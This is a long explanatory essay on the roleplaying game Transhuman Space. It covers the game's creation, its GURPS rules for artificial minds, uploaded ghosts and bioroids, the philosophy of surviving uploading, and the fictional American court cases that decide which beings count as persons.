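# Transhuman Space: AI personhood in a hard science fiction roleplaying game

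## What Transhuman Space is and how it was made

Transhuman Space is a science fiction setting for tabletop roleplaying games. The Canadian game designer David L. Pulver created it, and Steve Jackson Games, a publisher in Austin, Texas, released the first book in January 2002. Its stories take place in the solar system in 2100, where sapient computer programs, digital copies of dead people, manufactured workers and animals with engineered intelligence live beside ordinary humans. Some of these beings are legally persons and others are property, often depending on where they are. Players can take the role of any of them, so Pulver and his co-writers had to work out what each kind of being can do and how the people around it regard it.

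In a tabletop roleplaying game, a handful of people tell a story together. One, the game master, describes the world and plays everyone the other players' characters meet. Each of the other players decides what a single character does. The setting is the game's world, including its history, places and technology. Separate rules determine what characters can do and whether their attempts succeed. Transhuman Space uses its publisher's all-purpose rules, the Generic Universal Role-Playing System (GURPS), in which players build characters by spending points on useful traits and getting points back for handicaps.

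Phil Masters, in *Designer's Notes* (2002), an article about one of the supplements, sketched a character who shows how the point system works. Joe M'Duro is a security guard from an African village, built on only 50 points. GURPS rates everyone for strength, dexterity, intelligence and health, with 10 as the human average. Joe has 11, 12, 11 and 12. In the edition then in use, each of those steps above 10 took 10 points, so his attributes use 60. He gets back 10 points for poverty, 5 for a sense of duty to family and close friends, 10 for an obsession with finding his employer's killers, and 1 for each of two quirks. That brings his total to 33 points and leaves 17 for skills such as stealth and agronomy.

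Joe's companions are a dog with engineered intelligence, an AI that runs on the dog's implant, and a second AI that runs on Joe's wearable computer. Masters intended all four as possible player characters. He invented them partly to see how many characters he could fit into a picture that seems to show only one.

### The world of 2100

William H. Stoddard, a GURPS author who has run two campaigns in the setting, looked back on it in Black Gate's *A High-Tech Sandbox* (2023). Humans in the setting live everywhere from Mercury to the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, along with many machines that need no life support. Steve Jackson Games' *Transhuman Space* page describes China and America struggling for control of Mars while the Royal Navy patrols the asteroid belt. Pulver's *Designer's Notes* (2003) for the supplement *Deep Beyond* explains that America gets most of its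 energy from Saturn, where a huge operation mines helium-3 for fusion, so there are plenty of soldiers there too.

Jon F. Zeigler, a computer professional and amateur futurist who wrote the supplement *Fifth Wave*, devised most of the setting's Earth politics. He explains in *Designer's Notes* (2002) that he wanted a world no single nation could dominate. He made China the leading military power and the European Union the leader in technology, and put the United States third. He added India to these powers when his population and growth projections put it near the top. He also wanted a power with its own ideology, like the Soviet Union, so he invented infosocialism.

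Zeigler adapted Marx's argument that capitalists held their position by owning factories and machines, reasoning that in an information age they would hold it by owning ideas. He had been reading about Monsanto's lawsuits over patented seeds, AIDS drugs that were too expensive for the countries that most needed them, and Microsoft's guarded source code. An infosocialist government seizes intellectual property, pays its creators royalties and distributes it as it thinks best. In the game's setting, several countries in Southeast Asia and the Andes have formed the Transpacific Socialist Alliance on this basis and fought China in the Pacific War. Zeigler lists software source code and genetic sequences among the goods that corporations restrict access to. A good part of the population of 2100 consists of infomorphs, which are minds that exist as software, and bioroids, which are people assembled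 from engineered tissue, so disputes over who may copy information also concern who may copy them.

The term "Fifth Wave" extends a scheme by the futurist Alvin Toffler, who divided history into agricultural, industrial and informational waves. The setting adds two more. Fifth Wave societies are rich, and biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI have remade daily life in them, while much of the world is still in the third or fourth wave. An early plan for the series gave each group of societies its own book, with the working titles "Earth Plus" and "Earth Minus".

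People in the rich countries disagree about how far to use technology to remake human bodies and minds. Transhumanists want to do so, while their opponents, the preservationists, combine conservatism and environmentalism with caution about altering the human genome. Stoddard's Black Gate article places the heartland of preservationism in the European Union, whose Genetic Regulatory Agency has international powers to enforce it. The bloc with the best technology is thus also the most wary of using it on people. The biggest clash in the backstory was over Mars, where a libertarian group, the Duncanites, began terraforming illegally and then chose exile in the asteroid belt over punishment.

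SF Encyclopedia's *Transhuman Space* entry notes that the setting in 2100 is explicitly a world without a Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence that many transhumanists expected. Pulver assumed that a truly superior AI is too hard to build for that to happen. This assumption matters for personhood because it keeps most artificial minds close to the human level, where they can ask for rights but not simply take them. The entry adds that sexism and racism have mostly faded in this future, and that prejudice against constructed minds has taken their place.

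Persuasion has also become a technology in the setting, where specialists in the science of memetics can design ideas to spread from mind to mind. Zeigler's unofficial rules for memetics let players give a campaign, such as one to free the bioroids, a budget and a measurable result. The rules grade messages by difficulty: "Vote for Smith" is simple, "Support bioroid emancipation" is of medium complexity, and a whole religion is complex. In one example, a character with a skill of 16 takes a week to prepare complex ideas for a speech to 10,000 people. The penalties for the size of the crowd and the complexity of the message outweigh the bonus for preparation, so the target falls to 10. GURPS players roll three dice and succeed if the total is no higher than the target. A roll of 7 succeeds by 3, so about 3% of the audience, or 300 people, accept the ideas and start acting on them.

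### What Pulver wanted to change

Pulver explained his aims in an article on the core book for *Pyramid*, the publisher's magazine. He was reacting against the assumptions of earlier science fiction games, and above all against the assumption that machines cannot be the narrative equals of humans. GURPS gave him a practical way of acting on this. A player who builds an AI on the same number of points as a friend's human character can expect, at least on paper, an equal share in the story. (Whether points really measure that is another matter.)

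He also left out the aliens, interstellar travel, time travel, parallel worlds and psychic powers that players of the time took for granted. Stoddard's Black Gate article traces these to the older novels and *Star Trek*, on which most science fiction roleplaying had built since *Traveller* in 1977. Pulver kept robots, but divided each one into a mind, called an infomorph, and the machine body it runs on, called a cybershell, so that the infomorph can move to another body.

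Pulver also disliked how books and games portrayed life in space as an endless struggle in which one wrong move meant death. He thought people who had lived there for a generation or two might see it differently. For his *Deep Beyond* article he wrote a speech in which a Duncanite tells children to stay away from planets, where people walk about unshielded among bacteria and dodge streams of multi-ton vehicles on their way to work. The joke is useful in a setting like this one because it gets the reader used to seeing the ordinary human condition from outside.

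For that book, he read dozens of works on asteroid mining, helium-3 and space colonization. He opened the article with a passage from Winwood Reade's *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872), which predicts that science will transform human bodies and that people will leave Earth. He thought it a rather prescient summary of some transhumanist ideologies. SF Encyclopedia names Bruce Sterling's novel *Schismatrix* (1985) and the anime film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) as clear influences on the game. Stoddard suspected that bioroids also came from anime, and he traced the many-limbed "bush robots" to a proposal by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

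The game also had open ties to transhumanism, a real movement. Stoddard (2002), in *Transhuman Space*, an early review for the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, explained that the title refers to this philosophy and that the novelist Vernor Vinge is one of its main sources. Transhumanists quickly noticed the game. Andrew Clough (2002), in *Transhuman Space rpg*, told the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group, that the game's official site linked to the Extropy Institute, and he hoped it would expose more people to transhuman ideas.

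### From proposal to print

Parts of the setting are older than the project. Pulver had already used early versions of the Pacific War and the Transpacific Socialist Alliance in short fictional scenes for *GURPS Bio-Tech*, a rulebook on biotechnology. On 1 March 2000 he sent Zeigler a note that broadly described Transhuman Space and asked whether he would like to contribute. Zeigler was working on a similar setting, dated about 2150, which unlike Transhuman Space had aliens and faster-than-light travel. He saw that much of his material would carry over.

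Over March and April the two of them settled the social and political background with Sean Punch, the editor of the GURPS line, and Gene Seabolt. They first imagined an alliance led by Taiwan and Australia, then moved it to Southeast Asia when Pulver decided that he wanted Taiwan united with China and nobody found a socialist Australia quite believable. The agreed background went into a shared "story bible" for the line's writers.

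Pulver had begun with *Deep Beyond*, his book on the outer solar system, and intended it to open the series. Steve Jackson and Punch persuaded him that readers needed an introduction first. The core book then included some of what he had planned for *Deep Beyond* and parts of the chapters Zeigler wrote for *Fifth Wave* that summer.

Playtesters tried the core book in 2001, and it was shipping by late January 2002. In the company news collected on its *We're Doing Hellboy!* (2002) page, Steve Jackson Games announced on 10 January that it could not print the book in colour at anything like the original price without months of delay, and would publish a black-and-white paperback instead. On 27 January it listed the paperback, 208 pages for $29.95, as "now shipping", and Clough's post followed two weeks later. A copy of Pulver's notes that circulates online gives the release date as January 2001,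 which cannot be right if the playtest came afterwards. A 240-page hardback came out in the autumn, on 1 October according to the bookseller's listing in Schweitzer's *Transhuman Space RPG*. It included a short version of the GURPS rules, whereas buyers of the paperback needed two other rulebooks to play.

### The supplements and what they add

Stoddard called the setting rich and fascinating in his 2002 review, but he was not always sure how best to use it and wanted more guidance on possible storylines. Other players had the same trouble for years, and Masters wrote two of the supplements largely to help them. *Personnel Files* (2002) collects ready-made characters in teams of three or four, including three infomorphs in cybershells worth 500 points each. It also includes standard AIs as companions, because a character in 2100 may well have one AI in his skull and wear another.

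The second, *Changing Times* (2006), is half a guide for game masters and half a conversion to the Fourth Edition of GURPS. In *Designer's Notes for Transhuman Space* (2006), Masters says he kept hearing from gamers who felt lost in the huge, detailed world of 2100. He thinks this is partly because plots are harder to find than in games about killing monsters, since who or what counts as a monster in Transhuman Space is open to debate.

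He also restated Pulver's idea of Mutable Point Totals, under which a character's point value may rise or fall sharply with events. In his example, an adventurer named Tanith Tokamura Hecate is worth 173 points when data pirates shoot her dead. Her partner has her brain scanned and the resulting ghost installed in a repaired robot body, and Tanith wakes up worth 298 points. In many games a jump like that would ruin the balance between players, but Masters tells game masters who are nervous about it to embrace it.

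Other books add more kinds of artificial minds. *Fifth Wave* introduced the free meme, a non-sapient program with a fixed obsession that depends on computers run by other AIs. Almost everyone regards it as a nuisance or a menace and would delete it without hesitation. *Deep Beyond* (2003) describes an asteroid colony of racists that exports mind-clones of its political heroes. Pulver had also hoped to explore xoxes, illegal extra copies of sapient infomorphs, in that book. He wrote a short section comparing them to illegal migrant labourers, who are officially absent but often necessary to the economy, and decided to save the full treatment for a later book on America or the Pacific Rim.

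Jamais Cascio wrote *Broken Dreams* (2003), the supplement on the poorer half of Earth. Its *Transhuman Space Classic* listing on Warehouse 23, the publisher's online shop, describes obsolete cybertechnology and police-state software as part of daily life in poor and war-torn countries, so AI appears in the book partly as a tool of dictators. His *Toxic Memes* (2004) returned to the ideas, cults and rumours that spread through the population of 2100. Cascio, Masters and Zeigler also contributed to Teralogos News, a series of invented news reports e-mailed in 2002 and 2003, which the publisher has since collected in four free quarterly editions.

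The game had more than two dozen supplements by the end of 2013, according to Steve Jackson Games' *Was This Pyramid Built By Humans . . . Or Transhumans?* (2013). Several of the later ones finish the conversion that *Changing Times* began. *Shell-Tech* converts machine bodies and bioshells, the living bodies that infomorphs control, and *Bioroid Bazaar* (2015) converts modified humans and bioroids. *Bio-Tech 2100* (2015) goes further into the social side. Steven Marsh's announcement of it mentioned material on the legality and social stigma of artificial life, and on the skills a person would need to impersonate it.

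The line is still on sale, mostly as PDFs. Warehouse 23's *Transhuman Space Classic* is the core book with its original Third Edition rules, so groups playing the Fourth Edition will also want *Changing Times*. *Broken Dreams* is out of print but available as an $11 PDF, and *Shell-Tech* and *Bioroid Bazaar* cost $9 each. The newest of these titles is *The Pyramid Personnel*, an officially licensed release announced in *The Future Gets Personal With Transhuman Space* (Marsh, 2023). For this book, Masters revised six characters from old issues of *Pyramid* magazine, including a rogue AI that plays sociopathic pranks. Some of the new illustrations are AI-generated, according to Warehouse 23's *Transhuman Space* listing.

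## The kinds of mind and how the rules define them

Transhuman Space has so many kinds of character that its writers needed a guide to terminology. Steve Jackson Games' *Transhuman Space Style Guide* (2003) separates two terms that people often confuse. "Sentient" means self-aware, while "sapient" means able to reason. A dog or a spider is therefore sentient, a human is sapient, and a tree is neither. Sapience is what counts in the setting's politics, where the campaign for nonhuman rights is called pan-sapient rights.

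### Artificial minds and ghosts

AIs come in three grades: non-sapient (NAI), low-sapient (LAI) and sapient (SAI). GURPS Wiki, a community site, illustrates the difference with a video game character who greets the player at a door. An NAI gives the same greeting every time. An LAI can model the world well enough to form expectations, so it might remark that the player's journey must have been hard. An SAI thinks much as a person does, though a new one may seem as clueless as a young human. The publisher's guide classes an LAI as sapient, despite its name. Some programs become fully sapient by learning, and the setting calls these emergent intelligences.

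The number in a name like SAI-7 is the program's Complexity, which determines how powerful a computer it needs. RPGnet's *GURPS Templates*, a fan conversion whose prices differ from the official ones, gives an SAI-7 an IQ of 9, just below the human average. It costs 71 character points, or $50,000 in the setting's money. Each step up in Complexity adds one point of IQ and 20 character points and doubles the price, so an SAI-10 has an IQ of 12 and sells for $400,000. Whatever its IQ, an SAI never sleeps, has a photographic memory and thinks faster than a human.

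A ghost is a program copied from a human brain in a process that destroys the brain. Steven Ehrbar, in *Nonhuman Rights in the Transhuman United States* (2002), describes ghosts as sapient AIs made by uploading, which puts them in the same class as SAIs. In RPGnet's conversion, the two need equally powerful computers, but an SAI has handicaps that a ghost lacks: it is honest by design, owns nothing, and is Reprogrammable, meaning a master can program it to obey. A ghost also lacks the SAI's speed and mathematical talent.

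A scan that does not destroy the brain produces a shadow, which the fan wiki Tropedia describes as a poorer simulation than a ghost.

According to RPGnet's notes, a ghost starts to diverge from the original as soon as it becomes conscious, and every conscious copy after the first is a xox, which is usually illegal to run. A stored backup therefore becomes a xox only when someone starts it while another copy is running. At that moment, the xox may be as faithful to the dead person as the ghost is, differing only in having become conscious later.

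### Bodies, born and built

An infomorph can change cybershells, so the rules count points for the machine and the mind separately. Masters converted the wingbot, a flying cybershell from *Fifth Wave*, to the Fourth Edition. Its 240-point template covers its agility, sensors, built-in stunner and the fuel it burns, but not the mind, which has its own template. GURPS divides handicaps the same way, so mental ones move with the mind to a new body and physical ones stay with the old body. For example, the wingbot is mute, but an AI that moves from it to a shell with a voice can talk again.

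In RPGnet's version of a bioshell, the implanted computer replaces the brain. An implant alone doesn't make a bioshell. Joe M'Duro's dog, Rolphie, has an implanted AI, an SAI-7 named Gellert, but Rolphie's own brain still controls his body. Masters gave the dog an IQ of 8, and Gellert's original job was to help train him.

The style guide warns writers not to confuse bioroids with bioshells. A bioroid has a mind of its own, in a body assembled by nanotechnology. According to RPGnet's notes, manufacturers often leave the polymer or carbon scaffolding inside as a frame for the skeleton. A new bioroid usually becomes a functional adult after a year of training in virtual reality, where it often acquires a sense of duty or a compulsion to work. Early texts hinted that bioroids died young, but Steve Jackson Games' *Wish List for Transhuman Space* (2015) tells authors to assume they live at least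 a few decades.

Genetically altered humans grow from altered embryos. If the changes stay within the human genome, the person is a Genetic Upgrade. A parahuman has traits that no human genome contained before, such as the Aquamorphs' adaptations to life underwater. Uplifted animals come from other species, including dogs, dolphins, octopuses and gorillas. According to unsigned rules notes on the site tekeli.li, uplifted dogs in this setting should always have the handicap Dead Broke.

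Pulver's original rules required an infomorph to spend many points on spare bodies. Each was an advantage called a Vessel, which took 21 points for emergency space on a mainframe and 200 for a cyberdoll, a machine that looks human. In *Shell Games* (2003), Masters proposed dropping the Vessel rule and letting an infomorph move into any cybershell for which it had full access codes, as long as the computer was powerful enough. It would usually leave a cheap NAI to look after each empty body.

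His example is HEUROS-EPSILON, an SAI who works as a consulting engineer from a computer in Strasbourg. She owns a small machine called a Volkspider for hands-on jobs, and a cyberdoll for parties and for clients who are less comfortable with software. Under the old rules, she could spend 106 points to have the Strasbourg computer and the Volkspider as Vessels. Under the new ones, she spends 24 points, plus $39,900 for a better computer in the Volkspider, and also gets an NAI and an LAI secretary. Masters makes players spend points on the body with the highest point value their character can use, so that they can't choose a lower-value body and then move into a better one. HEUROS's character sheet therefore lists the cyberdoll as her body, although she normally lives in the Strasbourg computer.

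Shannon Appelcline wrote in the industry history *Designers & Dragons* (2011) that the game's posthuman characters began to show the limits of the GURPS rules of the time. The Vessel prices are one sign of this, and another is the Ganesh, an uplifted animal from *Fifth Wave* that takes 254 fewer points in the Fourth Edition, according to the tekeli.li notes. Pulver co-wrote that edition, so he had a chance to deal with such problems himself.

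### What freedom costs

GURPS also assigns a point value to a character's place in society. One example is the free meme, the obsessive non-sapient program from *Fifth Wave*, whose full template Masters published when he converted it to the Fourth Edition.

| Part of the template | Traits and their prices | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | IQ 2 below the human average | −40 |
| Advantages | AI package without Reprogrammable (42), Enhanced Time Sense (45), Indomitable (15), digital Possession (60), Single-Minded (5), Unaging (4), Unfazeable (15) | 186 |
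| Handicaps | Automaton without Slave Mentality (−45), Dead Broke (−25), Dependency (−25), fanaticism or obsession (−15), Social Stigma: Subjugated (−20) | −130 |
| Skills | Computer Operation (8), plus a choice of skills for getting into systems (12) | 20 |
| Total | | 36 |

Possession lets the free meme take over other computers, while Indomitable and Unfazeable make it very hard to sway or frighten. Its Dependency represents its need for another AI to run the computer. If that AI shuts down, the game master can make the free meme's cybershell lose a hit point every minute or stop.

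Automaton is a package of traits for a machine-like mind. *Artificial Intelligence*, an unofficial page of GURPS templates, gives each trait its own point value. Hidebound, Incurious and Selfless are worth −5 points each, No Sense of Humour −10, Low Empathy −20 and Slave Mentality −40. These add up to −85, but the table leaves out Slave Mentality and so lists −45. A character with Slave Mentality has almost no initiative and flounders without orders. An AI with the Reprogrammable trait, worth −10 points, must obey its master but can still have plenty of initiative. Most free memes have neither trait, since their creators want them to be as hard to control as possible.

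An AI can be Reprogrammable even if nobody currently controls it. Gellert's owner is dead and its control codes seem to be lost, but Masters still counts the trait as a handicap, provided that the game master can assume the codes are on file somewhere. Gellert's player so gets points for the risk that someone will take control of the AI.

The template also lists self-awareness as a "taboo trait", which no character of this kind can have. A player can spend points to make a free meme curious about the world, but not to make it self-aware. So by the style guide's definitions, a free meme isn't sentient even if it is a skilled programmer and a fast talker, although a spider is.

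Masters doesn't discuss what it means to give subjugation a point value as a handicap, so the conclusions here are inferences. If a government freed a free meme and people stopped despising it, it would go from 36 points to 56 without any change in its code. Its point value thus measures its situation as well as its abilities, and by that measure freedom is a gain. The points can't measure injustice, though, because the same rules give 25 for being mute or penniless and only 20 for being subjugated. They make more sense as estimates of how much each trait hinders a player. That would also explain why Slave Mentality is worth twice as many points as Subjugated, since a character who can't act without orders is harder to play than one whom the law treats as property.

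The compensation also goes to the player. If two friends build AIs on 100 points each and one AI is subjugated, its player has 20 more points to spend on skills. This keeps the game fair to both players, as Pulver wanted, but the AI is still subjugated.

Some of these characters also have a price in dollars. The style guide's rule of thumb for a bioroid is $75,000 plus $1,000 per character point, so a 70-point model costs $145,000. Taken literally, the formula lowers the price for every handicap in the bioroid's template, so the 5-point social stigma of RPGnet's bioroids would take off $5,000. For a cybershell, the guide squares the point cost and multiplies the result by five if the machine looks human. HEUROS's 170-point cyberdoll comes to $144,500, and RPGnet lists a cyberdoll at $145,000.

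### Whether Tanith survives

Masters calculates how the adventure that kills Tanith Tokamura Hecate takes her from 173 points to 298. Her ghost wakes up in a cyberdoll that she and her partner Grimalkin had captured earlier, because Grimalkin can't afford a new living body. Replacing her 87-point body with the 127-point cyberdoll adds 40 points. Being a ghost adds 86, and she earned 1 during the adventure. Grimalkin's loan to pay for this leaves a debt worth −2.

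The calculation assumes that the woman who died and the ghost who wakes up are one character. The ghost keeps Tanith's skills and contacts and gets the point for the adventure in which she died. But the rules alone can't show that Tanith survived, because a character sheet mostly records whom a player controls, and the same player could carry on with Tanith's daughter.

Most people in the setting who upload themselves believe that they will survive. Their belief needs something like the following argument:

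1. A person continues to exist as long as her psychology does, meaning her memories, character and intentions. She doesn't need the same body or brain.
2. Her psychology depends on how her brain is organised, so a program with the same organisation would have the same psychology.
3. The scan records that organisation accurately enough.
4. It doesn't matter that the psychology continues by way of a scan and a computer instead of living tissue.
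5. Therefore the ghost is the person whose brain the surgeons scanned.

The setting supplies the second and third premises, since ghosts work in it and RPGnet's notes call them perfect copies. The dispute is about the first and fourth premises.

Stoddard never believed that people survive as ghosts. He argues in his Black Gate article that a person who uploads commits suicide to make a copy, and that this is a kind of reproduction. His argument depends on the premise that even an exact copy is a different thing from its original. Shadows give this premise some support. If Tanith had a shadow made and walked out of the hospital, few people would think she had moved into the computer. It is hard to see why a better scan should move her there just because it also kills her. A defender of survival can answer that a shadow is a poor copy and so fails the third premise, but that answer wouldn't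 apply to a perfect scan that left the brain intact.

A second running copy makes the problem worse. Suppose someone starts two ghosts of Tanith at the same moment. Both have her memories and character, so by the argument above both are Tanith. But then they are also the same person as each other, which looks false once they have gone to different planets and stopped speaking. The believer could add that Tanith survives only if exactly one copy runs. Then whether the ghost on Mars is Tanith depends on whether a stranger on Luna has started another, even if the ghost never finds out. Or the believer could say that the first to wake is Tanith and the second is a xox. A court could apply that rule, but a one-second head start seems too small a difference to decide which one is Tanith.

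The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a third view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he discussed a machine that scans travellers, destroys them and builds replicas on Mars. He concluded that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival, and that one person's psychology can continue in two people at once. A believer in uploading who follows Parfit doesn't have to say which ghost is Tanith, but gives up the simple claim that the ghost is her. This seems the best defence of uploading, because it doesn't depend on who woke first or on what is happening on Luna.

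Stoddard can easily explain the second copy, since a parent can have two children. His view is harder to apply to minds that began as software. When HEUROS moves from Strasbourg to her cyberdoll for a party, one computer presumably gets a copy of her program and the other stops running it. If copying is always reproduction, each transfer kills her, including the one home. Stoddard could reply that a human is an organism while HEUROS has always been a program, so only the human dies in a transfer. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that an AI could survive a move that would kill a human, and it doesn't settle whether a running ghost is more like the human or the AI.

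Backups raise a similar question. The Extra Life trait covers them, and Tropedia notes that a restored infomorph forgets everything since its last save. On the survival view, this is like losing a few days to amnesia, but on Stoddard's view the trait may only provide a replacement, at least for a human's ghost. Stoddard's first group of players chose characters who disagreed about uploading, which he says helped.

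## Who counts as a person in law, and how AIs are controlled

A court has to decide whether Tanith's ghost still owns her property and whether deleting it is murder, though players can disagree about whether she survived. Ehrbar gives the most detailed answers in his article on United States law in 2100, published in *Pyramid* in September 2002, eight months after the core book. His court cases appear only in that article, so a game master can use the core book's America without them.

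Masters and Ehrbar differ slightly on what "xoxing" means. In *Notes on "Xoxing" in Transhuman Space* (2011), Masters wrote that on a strict reading of the core book, the word can mean copying any AI, and only copying ghosts is a really serious crime. Ehrbar also treats running a second copy of a ghost as a serious crime, but he uses "xox" only for those copies. Masters admits that many people, himself included, had come to assume that unrestrained copying of almost any AI was illegal.

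### Three rulings in the United States

The first case concerned LOGOS, an AI created by a federally funded project at MIT. In 2068 the attorney general of Massachusetts, Julia Kennedy Sanchez, sued on its behalf. She argued that LOGOS was a minor with no family, which made it a ward of the state, and that MIT was holding it in slavery. She wanted the state's Department of Social Services to take custody of LOGOS, as it would of an orphan.

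In *Sanchez v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, six Supreme Court justices reached a compromise. They reasoned that the people who wrote the Constitution and its amendments never meant "person" to include nonhumans, although many of them believed in sapient nonhumans such as angels and demons, so it did not matter whether LOGOS was sapient. The justices also said that it was immoral to treat such a being as mere property, but that they had no authority to amend the Constitution, however repugnant the result.

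The example of angels only partly answers the objection that the Framers couldn't have foreseen minds like LOGOS. Nobody in 1789 had power over an angel, so nobody had a reason to consider whether the law should protect one. Sanchez could also point to the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery without saying that the slave must be a person. MIT could answer that the word "slavery" already implies a person, since nobody thinks the amendment applies to horses. The justices would then have to decide whether LOGOS is more like a person or a horse, and the Framers' beliefs don't help much with that.

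Neither side liked the ruling. Pan-sapient groups hated the denial of personhood, while their opponents in the Born Human Movement worried that the remark about immorality was a sign of future intervention. Both hoped that new justices would change the law, but medical nanotechnology kept the old ones alive. The dispute then moved to politics, where Born Human had the first success. Sapient AIs got a limited set of anti-cruelty laws and no real rights, so their legal status is roughly that of farm animals.

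A few years later, Born Human tried to do the same to bioroids and lost its moderate supporters. Only a handful of states passed bioroid control laws, and the Supreme Court soon struck them down. In *Smith v. Michigan*, it ruled that Ashley Smith, a bioroid of the Sea Shepherd model, was a person and a citizen. The Court held that altering someone's genes, even far enough to take her outside *Homo sapiens*, merely extends the genetic divergence between races, and that states may not discriminate on that basis. It also found no constitutional basis for distinguishing people born naturally from people born with various degrees of medical intervention. On this view, assembly from vat-grown cells is a very high degree of intervention.

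Under federal pressure, every state then passed a compromise law that makes bioroids legal children from assembly until the age of majority, usually eighteen. A bioroid is usually a functional adult after a year of training, so she spends about seventeen years as an adult with the legal standing of a child, which is more than 40% of her life if she lives for forty years.

Pan-sapient groups want to cut this to a few years. Vermont passed a law to do so, but a state court ruled that it discriminated against naturally born people, who would still have to wait. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case because it raised no issue of federal law. The Vermont ruling is hard to defend on its merits, because equal protection usually means treating like cases alike, and a three-year-old bioroid with a trade isn't much like a three-year-old child.

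Bioroids always bothered Stoddard, and his players never wanted to explore them. He objected that even most of the supposedly free societies train them narrowly as labourers and limit their rights, and he found this revival of indentured servitude "creepy and even dystopian". If anything, bioroids are worse off than indentured servants in colonial America, who typically served four to seven years and many of whom had signed a contract, which bioroids never do. A bioroid's makers may also have given her a compulsion to work.

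Some of this criticism might not apply to Ehrbar's America, where ordinary child labour laws would keep a one-year-old bioroid from working. But few employers would then pay $145,000 for one, so either the states have made an exception or the manufacturers mostly sell abroad. Ehrbar doesn't say which, or who acts as the bioroid's parent.

Ghosts were the last major battleground. Born Human, already tottering, fell apart over whether to accept minds that had once been human. In the meantime Congress recognised each ghost as the legal continuation of the person whose brain the surgeons had scanned. Biochauvinist groups challenged the act and lost. The Court's reasoning in *Soros v. Zapata* had two steps:

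1. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress power over naturalisation, with no limit on who or what it may naturalise. Congress may therefore make ghosts citizens.
2. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids the states to abridge the privileges of citizens. No state may therefore declare a ghost a nonperson.

Ehrbar calls the Court's grounds "thin reeds" and thinks the Court was in practice upholding a popular political consensus. He's right that they are thin. The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to "persons born or naturalized" in the United States, so a critic can argue that a ghost must already be a person before Congress can naturalise it. Naturalisation is also meant for people who aren't citizens yet, so a ghost's need for it suggests that the ghost is a new person rather than the continuation of an American who was already a citizen.

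The Court also relied on the legal personhood of corporations, which fits badly with *Sanchez*, because a corporation isn't human either. O'Keefe (2018) concluded in *On the (in)applicability of corporate rights cases to digital minds* that corporate rights probably aren't a useful analogy for the rights of digital minds. One difference is that a corporation's rights can protect its owners, whereas a ghost needs rights for itself.

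### The second copy

The act allows only one copy of a person to be active at a time. Activating another is a felony that carries two to ten years in prison. The extra copy, or xox, is a nonperson, like an SAI, and its existence is illegal.

If a hospital in Chicago starts Tanith's ghost on Monday, and a technician secretly starts a second one from the same scan on Tuesday, only the first is a citizen, though both expect to be. The technician may go to prison, and the authorities may delete the second ghost, although she has done nothing wrong. Supporters of pan-sapient rights challenged this rule, but the Court upheld it on the grounds that xoxes like the second ghost aren't different enough from SAIs to have constitutional protection from destruction. Yet the first ghost, who is a citizen, is no more different from an SAI than the second is.

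| Being | Human species? | Origin | Sapient? | Continues a born human's mind? | Standing in American law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioroid | Not necessarily | Assembled from tissue | Yes | No | Person, but a child until about eighteen |
| SAI | No | Written as software | Yes | No | Nonperson with protection from cruelty |
| Ghost | No | Copied from a brain | Yes | Yes | Citizen |
| Xox of a ghost | No | Copied from a brain | Yes | Yes | Nonperson, illegal to run |

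Sapience can't be the legal criterion, since all four have it. The Court rejected species as the criterion in *Smith*, although it would explain *Sanchez*. Human ancestry fits the rulings better, and the comparison with racial divergence suggests that the justices had something like it in mind. By that criterion Ashley Smith is a person and LOGOS is not, although a bioroid with enough genes from other species would be hard to classify. Ghosts qualify because they continue a human life. Xoxes would also qualify for that reason, so Congress added a requirement of uniqueness, which depends on whether other copies are running.

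This has some strange results. If someone destroys Monday's Tanith, the hospital can presumably start a fresh copy, which would be a citizen. Ehrbar doesn't explain whether Tuesday's Tanith could take the vacant place instead. If she can, every xox has a motive for murder. If she can't, her friends might shut her down, restart her from her own file and argue that she is now the only active copy.

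The rulings are easier to reconcile if they are read as settling who decides which beings are persons. The Constitution covers beings of human stock, Congress may add others, and Congress has added one copy of each person who uploads. A ghost's rights therefore come from a political choice, and Congress could make the same choice for SAIs. That is the long-term goal of Sapient Rights Watch, the mainstream pan-sapient organisation, and after *Soros* it wouldn't need the Court to overturn *Sanchez*. Ghosts are also vulnerable because their rights depend on Congress, which the Alliance for Biosapience is lobbying to repeal them. Bioroids are safer because their personhood rests on the Constitution.

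### The case for each side

Edina Smith of Sapient Rights Watch says that sapient beings are people, whatever the Court said. Two real philosophers, Schwitzgebel and Garza, make a fuller argument in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They argue that some possible AIs wouldn't differ from human beings in any morally relevant respect and would therefore deserve similar moral consideration. In their view, our duties to such AIs wouldn't be appreciably reduced because they were nonhuman or because they owed their existence to us, and we would probably owe them more for having made them. Sanchez's lawsuit fits this argument well, since she treated LOGOS as a child whose makers had failed it.

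An opponent of AI personhood has to find a morally relevant difference. The biochauvinists Ehrbar quotes mostly offer slogans, such as that bioroids are machines made of meat. A better argument is that a manufacturer can decide what an SAI wants. If SAIs could vote, a company could build ten thousand of them before an election, each sincerely wanting whatever suited the company. Copying ghosts raises a similar problem, and Masters thinks it is taboo because the public doesn't want digital minds to multiply, take over the Web by weight of numbers and all demand votes.

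Humans are open to manipulation too, as a pan-sapient activist could reply, especially in a world with a science of memetics. But nobody can produce ten thousand adult humans in an afternoon, so the argument against automatic votes is strong. It is a much weaker argument for owning SAIs or deleting xoxes, since foreigners can't vote in American elections either and killing one is still murder. The biochauvinist's best response is that sparing xoxes would reward the crime of creating them, because someone willing to spend ten years in prison could permanently bring thousands of allies into the world. Congress could remove much of that incentive by letting xoxes live without a vote, though it would still have to find computers to run them on.

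In Ehrbar's America, the campaigners fall into more than two camps. The reorganised Born Human Movement defends ghosts but wants to repeal the laws that give bioroids personal rights, which is consistent if rights depend on having once been born. The Alliance for Biosapience opposes rights for ghosts but is neutral about uplifted animals. Labour unions founded the more extreme Biolife Defense Committee to fight automation, and its chapters have faced repeated investigations over vandalism and the destruction of ghosts. The Pansapient Action League commits property crimes against biotechnology firms, companies that program SAIs, and federal law enforcement.

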